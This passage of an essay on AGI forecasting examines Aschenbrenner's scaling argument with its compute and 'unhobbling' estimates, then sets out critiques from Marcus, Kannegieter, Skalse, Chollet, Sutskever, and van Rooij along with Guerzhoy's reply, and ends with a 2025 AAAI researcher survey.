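|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
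| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3 | 4 | about 5 | 6 |
| Share of the earlier jump | | 50–67% | 67–89% | 83–111% | 100–133% |
| Time to train GPT-4 again | 3 months | 2 hours | 13 minutes | 1 minute | 8 seconds |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is ten times higher than the yearly rates imply. Part of the gap may arise because the end of 2027 is nearly five years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023. Otherwise, reaching five orders of magnitude requires the $100 billion cluster that Aschenbrenner called only plausible. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a mostly sympathetic account from early 2025, cites slightly slower algorithmic progress, with the compute needed halving every eight or nine months. Over four years, that gives 1.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude instead of two.

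The conclusion depends on which column is used. With five or six orders of magnitude, models would make roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is what Aschenbrenner predicts by 2027. With three, the low end of his range, they would make only half to two thirds of that jump. He likens three orders of magnitude to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The sum also leaves out how much effective compute AGI requires. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows, and he bases his most interesting argument on this uncertainty. He used to spread his expectations for AGI over many decades, since this one didn't seem special. He then spread them over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead, and developers are passing through those unusually fast. He expected about ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s, while Moore's law, the historical trend in chip density, had brought 1 to 1.5 per decade.

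Suppose someone thinks AGI needs between zero and fifteen orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4 had, with every value equally likely. An increase of five orders of magnitude by 2027 would then give a one in three chance of AGI by that year. An increase of three would give one in five, and six would give two in five. Even the lowest of these is a large probability for such a short period, so the argument justifies taking early dates seriously. But the upper limit of fifteen is invented, and someone who thinks that more of the same training will never produce AGI would put much of the probability on no amount of compute being enough.

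Aschenbrenner's argument also implies a slowdown. He expects spending to approach what the economy can bear once a cluster costs a trillion dollars. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once, and companies will already have hired most of the available talent. If the current growth in compute doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, AGI "might be a long way out". His forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AGI lies within the next few orders of magnitude, and we cannot tell that from the curves.

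### Unhobbling

The table has no row for unhobbling because Aschenbrenner could not measure it on the same scale, but he had evidence that the gains were large. In one study, people liked the answers of a small model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback as much as those of an untuned model over a hundred times larger. Epoch AI surveyed techniques such as tool use and found that, on many benchmarks, they typically helped as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on tasks that require a model to act on its own. The base model succeeded on 5 percent of them, the version OpenAI first released on 20 percent, and a version with better training and tools on nearly 40 percent.

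The forecast depends on more such gains. Without them, Aschenbrenner writes, developers might end up with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago, has read none of the company's documents and cannot use a computer. GPT-4 also could not think for long. He estimates that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amounted to a few minutes of thought, while a model that could use millions could think for the equivalent of months.

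To estimate what longer thinking might be worth, Aschenbrenner borrowed a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved the same way, increasing their thinking from hundreds of tokens to millions, or four orders of magnitude, would be worth a little over three orders of magnitude of training compute. That is as much as the whole low-end forecast, so a single analogy with a board game can double the total. Hex is also an unusually favourable case because every game has a clear winner.

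In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a reply in Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) doubted that such changes could supply what was missing. A model with internet access still has to judge which information to trust, and reasoning in steps helps only if the model picks the right steps and gets each one right. Kannegieter thought both abilities required the general intelligence that unhobbling was supposed to release.

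METR's result is a good answer to part of this. The success rate rose eightfold with the same base model, so GPT-4 already had the ability to do much of what it seemed unable to do. But the result identifies those abilities only after someone has elicited them. When a model fails a task, Aschenbrenner cannot tell whether it lacks a tool or the ability. He wrote that GPT-4's "raw intelligence is (mostly) there", but he could attribute any failure to hobbling until someone has tried every way to remove it.

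### The school-age chart

The essay's best-known chart plots effective compute on a logarithmic scale against the year. A second scale on the right compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The projected line rises to the level of an automated AI researcher.

Only the left-hand scale is based on measurement, and even those figures are "rough estimates", according to the caption. The labels on the right are Aschenbrenner's impressions, which he formed by asking at what age a person would impress us by doing what each model did. GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 could write complicated code and outscored most high-school students on their own exams. Aschenbrenner conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed"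 but found the analogy informative.

The labels turn a ranking into a scale with equal steps, which the forecast requires. The ranking of GPT-4 above GPT-3 and GPT-3 above GPT-2 is undisputed, but predicting where another five orders of magnitude would lead also requires knowing how much ability each one adds. On Aschenbrenner's figures, the step from preschooler to elementary schooler took about two orders of magnitude and the step to high schooler took between 2.5 and 4, and two steps of different sizes are not enough to establish a rate.

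He also remarked that AI was developing at about three times the pace of a child. A child takes thirteen years to go from a preschooler of four to a high-school student of seventeen, and the models took four. Another four years at the same pace would produce the equivalent of someone of about thirty, old enough to have a doctorate, which is roughly where the chart ends. But equal numbers of years may not bring equal gains in ability. Children learn to reason about almost everything between four and seventeen, while people between seventeen and thirty mostly acquire knowledge and experience in a profession. This could mean that the next jump is easier than the last, or that it depends on a kind of on-the-job learning that the earlier labels don't cover.

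Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied the day after the chart appeared. In *AGI by 2027?*, he wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, but very few reliably. He would not hire it, even with a robot body, for the jobs those students often do, such as lifeguarding or working in a restaurant or grocery store. Smart students also win science fairs with original ideas, which GPT-4 did not do on its own. He objected most to the chart's double axis, which he said "presupposes its own conclusion". Placing human ages beside the compute scale assumes that models develop with more compute as people do with age, which is what the chart is meant to show.

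Aschenbrenner can be defended against the lifeguard example because he was forecasting remote work and expected that robotics might take longer. Marcus also called every data point on the chart imaginary, which is unfair to the compute estimates but not to the labels. Later models have shown originality that GPT-4 could not, as in their mathematical results of 2026. But none of these answers fixes the problem with the chart's double axis. Employers can learn something about a young person from an exam score because people who do well in exams tend to have other abilities too. A model trained on enormous amounts of text can do well in exams without those abilities, so a high-school exam result doesn't show that it can do everything else a high-school student can.

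Another objection is that GPT models do not learn the way children do. A preschooler is remarkable less for current abilities than for picking up language, games, tools and household rules all at once. A four-year-old can grow into a researcher, whereas GPT-2 could never have become GPT-4 by its own efforts, and OpenAI had to train a new model. Yet Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers at the top of the chart to learn from experience as people do, though no step on the chart introduces that ability. He did see part of this problem. He listed the lack of long-term memory among GPT-4's limitations and noted that models could not turn what they learned from a prompt into lasting skill. He hoped that letting models practise on material and then training them on the results would fill the gap.

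### Data, reasoning and reliability

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a shortage of text could make his forecast wrong. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cited research that found almost no further benefit after sixteen repetitions. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter as much as the internet but would not become AGI.

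He expected researchers to find a way round this, and explained why by comparing how models and people read a mathematics textbook. In training, a model in effect skims the book once. A student reads a few pages, thinks, tries some problems, gets them wrong and tries again. If models could learn like the student, they would get more from the same text. He cited AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, as a precedent. It began by imitating expert games and then improved by playing against itself millions of times.

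Kannegieter described this as faith that researchers would find a solution. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner's own source, a talk on AlphaGo, warned that most tasks lack a criterion for reward. Go has one because every game ends in a win or a loss. Kannegieter added that much expertise has never been written down, and that some experts could not explain what they do. Computer-generated data might help, but to make it representative of the world, developers would need to know what the world is like where their existing data don't cover it.

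Since this exchange, reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, much as the rules of Go determine a winner. This is close to what Aschenbrenner hoped for. But Kannegieter's objection still applies to work whose quality is hard to check, which includes a good deal of skilled work.

Kannegieter also argued from 2024 test results that language models could not reason. Models that had learned that A is B often failed to infer that B is A. GPT-4 got fewer than 10 percent of multiplications right when the numbers had five or more digits. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation, the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. He concluded that models matched patterns and had not learned the underlying rules.

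Such lists are the weakest argument against Aschenbrenner, who had collected examples of them. The researchers who introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021 wrote that relying only on larger budgets and models would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The best models then solved about 5 percent of the problems. By mid-2022 the best score was 50 percent, far above what professional forecasters had predicted, and by 2024 it exceeded 90 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his exams before 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later.

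The MATH example supports Aschenbrenner's advice not to bet against deep learning better than it supports projecting progress from compute. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50 percent, answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, so its developers had done more than enlarge a model. MATH's creators were therefore partly right about what progress would require, though it came sooner than they expected.

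Kannegieter's argument about reliability is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any one score. Research builds on earlier results, so a fabricated one can ruin everything that follows. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred steps without an error. Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination", the usual term for such fabrications, only once in 165 pages. But Aschenbrenner did suggest using reinforcement learning to teach models to notice and correct their mistakes. If a model catches most of its errors, they no longer compound in this way. Models now complete long software tasks, which suggests that they can catch their errors at least where running a program exposes them.

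### The essay's reception

Many readers outside the laboratories first encountered the case for scaling through Aschenbrenner's essay. Goldman reports that investors and national security officials passed it around, and that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that it mostly repackaged what people inside the leading laboratories already believed. In September 2024 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab advertised a public conversation between Aschenbrenner and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, using the chapter's summary as the abstract (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024).

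Some people who worried about AI safety valued the publicity. Others told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch, or that talk of a race with China would help cause one. Marcus thought the dates sensationalist but agreed that the world was badly unprepared for AGI. Kannegieter also agreed, and considered this a reason to get the dates right. If leaders believe that a contest for national survival will be decided in three years, they may justify almost anything, while another ten years would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments.

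Other critics objected to Aschenbrenner's introduction, which says that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, understand what is coming and that the rest of the world will soon wake up. This flatters him and makes disagreement look like ignorance, but it doesn't make his figures for compute and algorithmic efficiency wrong. Critics also complained that he treated orders of magnitude of compute, algorithmic gains and ability as one quantity. That complaint is fair for ability, which has no unit in the essay, but not for the other two, which can be measured. Compute is counted in operations, and researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it saves at equal performance.

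The New Atlantis accepted most of the calculation but raised what it called the deepest objection, that Aschenbrenner, like many computer scientists, had narrowed "general intelligence" to success on metrics such as exams and programming problems. One reply is that his threshold for AGI was doing a whole job, and that automating AI research would have enormous consequences whether or not philosophers called the result intelligent. The New Atlantis largely granted this, since programs that write better programs would be powerful in any case. But his evidence that AI would reach the threshold came mostly from exams and benchmarks, so his argument still has a gap between passing a test and doing a job.

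### Trendlines and dates

Aschenbrenner wrote that the people who had foreseen recent progress had simply "trusted the trendlines", and that his forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". His opponents answered that this was mere extrapolation. Marcus complained that in his chart Aschenbrenner assumed future progress would be like the past, and ignored limits on energy and compute and unsolved problems such as planning and reasoning.

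Extrapolation is a reasonable method when a trend has lasted a long time and nobody has a better theory. Aschenbrenner could point out that predictions that progress would stall had failed repeatedly, and that anyone predicting a sudden stop in algorithmic progress should give a reason. Critics could reply that extrapolation depends on good measurements. His trends in compute and efficiency concern inputs, and the relationship that matters most for AGI, between effective compute and the ability to do a job, has no units. He argued in a footnote that performance on useful tasks also improves smoothly with scale if one chooses the right measure, citing OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on programming problems. But smooth improvement on short programming problems doesn't show that the ability to do research would improve in the same way.

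Popular accounts often left out this distinction. The newsletter Every summarised the chart as showing that each tenfold increase in investment brings a predictably large leap in capabilities, and that AI able to do AI research was two or three such increases away. Aschenbrenner had estimated the growth in inputs, but he added the size of the leap by analogy.

His essay also encouraged people to argue about dates. Marcus and Kannegieter both put 2027 in their titles. Kannegieter said the obstacles he listed could all be solved in principle, but that solving them would take new tools and more time. He noted that surveyed AI researchers gave machines an even chance of automating work like AI research by 2060. If AGI arrived in 2037, Kannegieter would have been right that it would take longer, and Aschenbrenner could still have been right that it would come from scaling.

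*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario based partly on extrapolated trends. That November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Someone can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think that AGI will probably arrive after it.

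Several of Aschenbrenner's nearer-term forecasts, including one on AI spending, had come true by November 2026, according to a New Yorker article that Varun quotes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Is Now Building Itself* that Aschenbrenner, in his latest letter to investors, now predicts about three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 alone, because AI has begun to speed up its own development.

People still argue about AGI by predicting dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, by giving their odds that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through a rapid burst of self-improvement. Kokotajlo put the odds above 50 percent and Erdil put them at around 20, which both agreed was not a huge difference. Two people could give the same odds while disagreeing about whether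 larger models are enough, so such a forecast explains little about why a model with more compute should be able to do a researcher's job.

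## The case that scaling curves do not show AGI is coming

Most critics of the inference from scaling to AGI accept the measured curves but dispute what follows from them. Their arguments have different premises, so refuting one does not refute the others. Someone can think that AGI is near and still reject scaling as the reason. A few critics think they can prove that machine learning will never produce AGI.

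### Prediction error and ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in mid-2024 that people misread scaling laws. The laws describe only how perplexity falls, which hardly matters to users. Users care whether a larger model can do new things, which no scaling law predicts. Larger models had gained new abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue. They suggested that it might stop if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, because more data would no longer help once it covered every task that people write about. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

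Narayanan and Kapoor added that a trendline doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose for decades and then levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and were mostly pointless. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines came to value fuel efficiency above speed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and that when to stop would also be a business decision.

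When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and computers kept getting more powerful. Airline passengers, by contrast, travel no faster than they did in the 1970s. If pretraining is like clock speed, it could stall while models keep improving through other methods. The gains from reinforcement learning since 2024 fit that pattern.

Later events contradicted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements. They thought company heads were playing down AGI because a plateau was coming, but by early 2026 Amodei was confidently predicting AGI. They wrote that cost had replaced capability as the barrier to adoption, especially for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task. Models have since learned to finish far longer software tasks, so capability was still a barrier. The original mathematics that models produced in 2026 also counts against the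 idea that they can do little beyond their training data. But Narayanan and Kapoor did name programming as a field where models might improve by learning from their own attempts, and it became one of the fields with the largest gains. Nobody has tested their main forecast, because developers have never relied on scaling alone.

A defender of scaling can reply that models have become more useful as their loss has fallen, as happened from Gopher to Chinchilla. Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear without warning, but we can expect a better predictor to be more useful even without a precise law. This reply is enough to justify training the next model, but an argument for AGI also depends on particular abilities appearing at some level of loss, which neither Kaplan's team nor Hoffmann's measured.

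Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues that a falling loss curve is not enough to show that AGI is coming. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, which Skalse wrote soon after ChatGPT's release, uses the deliberately silly example of a program that stores all its training text in a table and predicts the next word by looking up the words before it. With enough text and memory, its loss would fall to the irreducible level, so anyone who argues that falling loss must eventually bring AGI would have to say the same of the table. Nobody could ever build it, however, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 possible passages of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

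Believers in scaling therefore have to show that language models will reach the required loss with a practical amount of data and compute. The measured curves help their case, because language models improve far faster than a table would. But they also have to estimate the required loss, and the Direct Approach showed how much that estimate depends on guesswork.

### The first-step fallacy

A much older objection is that progress along a path does not show that the path leads to the goal. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers treated an early success as evidence that the last step would follow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, called this the "first-step fallacy". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put it first in a list of fallacies about AI in a 2022 lecture. She quoted Dreyfus's description of the belief that AI lies at the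 end of a continuum, "so that any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

The comparison between trees and the moon proves little, because we know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is, but we don't know the equivalent facts about AGI. Skalse offers better evidence by describing methods that worked well on one version of a problem but could not be extended to a harder one. Decision trees, which classify things by a series of simple questions, can correctly label 45 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but nobody can get them to 99 percent. Game-tree search with clever rules of thumb beats any human at chess but fails at Go. Skalse concludes that most methods that reach one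 level of performance tend to fall short of the next.

These cases make it reasonable to doubt any method that has not yet reached its goal. But they don't show which methods will fail, and neural networks trained on more data have passed many levels at which other methods stopped. Language models also differ from earlier programs in breadth. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a reply to the paper in which Mitchell set out her fallacies, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but denies that GPT-3 was nearly as narrow as a chess program. It suggests that if a chess program has 0.001 percent of general intelligence, GPT-3 has 1 percent, which is closer in orders of magnitude to 100 percent than to 0.001 percent. The figures are invented, and they assume the single scale of generality that Dreyfus rejected. Still, a language model can attempt almost any task that someone can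 put into words, while a chess program can only play chess.

Dreyfus thought the continuum had been broken by the commonsense knowledge problem, the difficulty of giving a machine the countless everyday facts that people take for granted. Language models have since overcome much of this problem, which counts against the view that it would stop AI altogether. But they learned common sense from text, whereas the researchers Dreyfus criticised had tried to write it down as rules. Someone in 1970 could therefore have been right that machines would acquire common sense but wrong to expect that writing more rules would achieve it. AGI could likewise arrive, but through different methods from today's.

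Pointing out the fallacy therefore puts the burden of proof on those who extrapolate, but it gives no reason to expect scaling to fall short of AGI. A sceptic who argues that it will fall short has to name something that larger models will still lack.

### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2019 that separates intelligence from skill. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His formula gives a system more credit the less a task resembles anything it has met before, and less credit the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed to master the task.

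"On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but if neither had a head start, the first is about ten thousand times more intelligent by this measure. Scaling improves skill largely by adding practice, and Chollet's formula gives a lower score to a learner that needs more practice to reach the same skill. A model's benchmark scores could therefore rise for years while its intelligence, by this definition, stayed the same.

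Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, applied the same idea to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard very generously assumed that a human professional plays sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, or 23 years of nonstop play. Even so, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. Some top players believed that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because opponents who played it repeatedly learned to beat it, while its own skills did not change.

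Bouchard argues that slow learning matters even if developers can supply 2,500 times the experience, because for many kinds of work the data don't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy are available, even for training therapists, and business and government negotiations take place in private. Jobs also change. A worker who faces a new tool or a competitor's new tactic has to adapt after a few examples, and past data can't cover a situation that has only just arisen. A system that cannot learn on the job may be unable to do such work, which links Chollet's definition to AGI in the practical sense.

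The comparison with AlphaStar is weaker than it looks, because a person who starts playing StarCraft already understands objects, maps, armies and money, and inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet's formula counts such advantages, but Bouchard's figure leaves out the inherited ones. Language models also learn slowly only in training. Once trained, they can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while their parameters stay fixed. If larger models need fewer examples to master tasks that are truly new to them, then scaling does raise intelligence by Chollet's definition. Researchers study whether this is so using problems designed to be unlike anything in the training data.

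Bouchard also claimed that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in data and compute would change this. Within a year, models produced original results in mathematics that refuted the claim. The argument about adapting to change doesn't depend on the claim, but Bouchard's confidence that AGI wouldn't arrive soon did. The essay put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and a later note put it below 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. Odds that extreme are hard to defend after such a large error about what current methods could do.

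### Ingredients that may be missing

Skalse collected more specific candidates for what neural networks lack. One is understanding, as opposed to elaborate memorisation. For example, a simple, fully connected network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones will not reliably copy even numbers, because every number in its training ended in 1. A person would see at once that the task is to repeat the input. Similarly, GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not find its way through a small maze described in words, which suggested that it had memorised a lot of chess and had not learned to search for a route.

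Another argument that neural networks may reach a limit draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. People can think thoughts they have never encountered, such as that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's. Anyone who can imagine a blue block on a red one can also imagine a red block on a blue one. Fodor inferred that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules, as people build sentences from words. Neural networks seem to represent things differently, by placing similar items near each other in a mathematical space, which may limit them. Skalse found this persuasive but thought the conclusion suspiciously strong. One reader replied that digital computers also produce exact symbols from continuous electrical currents. Skalse agreed that a network could in principle contain such symbols but doubted that training would produce them.

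Skalse's last candidate is lasting memory. Developers fix a model's parameters after training. If they later train it on new material, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can partly work around this by letting a model write notes and consult them later, but a model that can read notes about a skill doesn't necessarily have that skill.

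Another commenter objected that most of these arguments would also show that people are not generally intelligent, since people forget things and human brains are networks of neurons too. Skalse answered that a brain does not start blank and does not learn by the same algorithm, so it may succeed where artificial networks fail. This answer avoids the absurd conclusion but weakens the arguments, because if brains can do these things for reasons nobody has identified, nobody knows that artificial networks can't. Skalse did not think any of the arguments strongly refuted the scaling hypothesis, and put substantial probability on both early and late dates for AGI.

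Gary Marcus is more certain. In March 2022 he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall", because the measures that improved with scale did not capture real comprehension and because scaling laws were observations that might stop holding. Altman and others ridiculed him. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared himself vindicated. His main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that had taken 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. It gave him a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

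These failures show that Grok 3 was unreliable, not that the scaling law had broken. Under the Chinchilla law, 15 times the compute removes a little under 40 percent of the excess loss, so we should expect a better model that still makes mistakes. Marcus's distinction between kinds of task is more useful. Like Kannegieter, he doubted that methods that work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, would work as well in the open-ended world. His conclusion is milder than his headline, since he allows that scaling may be part of the solution and asks for new ideas alongside it.

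Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Marcus in 2022 but has since become a leading sceptic himself. He argues that a machine must learn how the physical world behaves before it can plan sensibly, and that it will learn this largely from video and other sensory data, not from predicting text. He left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn this way. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, made a related argument in a report on the future of the field. The robotics chapter of AAAI (2025) argues that text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and that even watching video does not teach a system how to act. But if AGI means cognitive work, much of that work takes place in text and software, where a model can already act and see the results.

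### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling carry particular weight because he did so much to establish it. He helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built the GPT models, and gave the best-known version of the compression argument. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports what he told Dwarkesh Patel: the field had an "age of research" from 2012 until 2020, then spent about five years mainly on scaling, and would return to research in 2026. He allowed for a few years' error either way.

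His reason resembles Chollet's. According to The Decoder (2025), he said that models need to learn more efficiently, as people do, and that he had ideas for achieving this but could not discuss them freely. When some people took him to mean that progress was over, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever thus directly rejects the scaling hypothesis, even though he expects the curves to continue. His view still allows for AGI soon, since a new idea could arrive at any time and would probably need enormous compute to exploit. He also has a stake in this view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories spend, so it needs research to matter more than size. Amodei, who expects scaling to be enough, has the opposite interest. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't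 settle their disagreement, because the laboratories publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of it came from new ideas rather than more compute.

### A proof that AGI is intractable

Some critics go further and argue that machine learning cannot produce AGI within any realistic amount of time. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof of this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that AGI is possible in principle, but they dispute the claim that it is inevitable.

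They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a program that behaves like a person. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If a person might show any of ten behaviours out of a thousand possible ones, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

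The other assumptions also favour the engineer. Her data contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

Even so, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if even the fastest method of solving it takes a time that grows faster than any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the number of bits in the input. If the time doubles with each extra bit, a situation that takes a hundred bits to describe requires about 10^30 steps, and real situations take far more bits than that.

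The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a promise that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved this problem intractable, on the standard assumption that no fast method exists for a large family of hard problems.

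Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did, there is almost certainly no pattern to find. Her method would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so she cannot have such a method.

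From this, van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They say such a system will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it seems. They add that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure for finding it, and that their theorem rules out any such procedure.

### What the proof leaves out

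Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. That includes distributions in which a cryptographic function scrambles the answers so that nobody can learn them. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution quickly, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that can't be learned quickly.

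Guerzhoy tested the proof by substituting other tasks. Every step still holds when "recognise the photographs in ImageNet" replaces "behave like a person", yet neural networks have classified ImageNet's photographs successfully since 2012. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or brighter than a medium grey. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

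A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Some types of network suit images well, and another might suit human behaviour. An argument that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm would have to account for people's limited working memory. People do long calculations on paper, and data that include the written steps are much easier to learn from.

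The theorem's low bar creates a further problem, because language models already do far better than chance at continuing a text, which is a kind of human behaviour. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, but it shows that such a result may have little bearing on situations of the size people face. A system could also do a scientist's work without behaving as a scientist would.

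Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and rightly agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved it inevitable. Scaling laws do not guarantee that training will find a program with general intelligence, however long it goes on. But the claim that AGI is very likely doesn't require a guarantee, and the failed proof gives no reason to think it unlikely.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a different impossibility claim, that no model of any kind can capture the complex systems that produce intelligence. They argue that people act in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where even a very long record of the past may not be enough to work out the odds of future events. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the tests. This objection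 is fair for many tests, but it cannot explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Their main argument seems to demand too much, because people also act in unpredictable environments without an accurate model of them, and a machine would only have to cope about as well as people do.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

AAAI surveyed its community of AI researchers for a report published in March 2025. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

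The survey had 475 respondents. 67 percent worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55 percent answered those on reasoning and 31 percent those on robotics. Far fewer than 475 people may therefore have answered the AGI question, perhaps those with the strongest views. "Unlikely" also has no fixed meaning, and a respondent who put the chance at 20 percent could reasonably have chosen it. The question also did not distinguish larger pretraining runs from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which were developing quickly at the time.

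Some of these views seem to have depended a good deal on older expectations. In the same survey, 62 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logical statements, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level. Language models' later results in mathematics make that look doubtful, although the systems sometimes use symbolic tools such as proof checkers. Academic researchers may also have underestimated methods they could not afford to try, and employees of the large laboratories may overrate the methods their companies sell.

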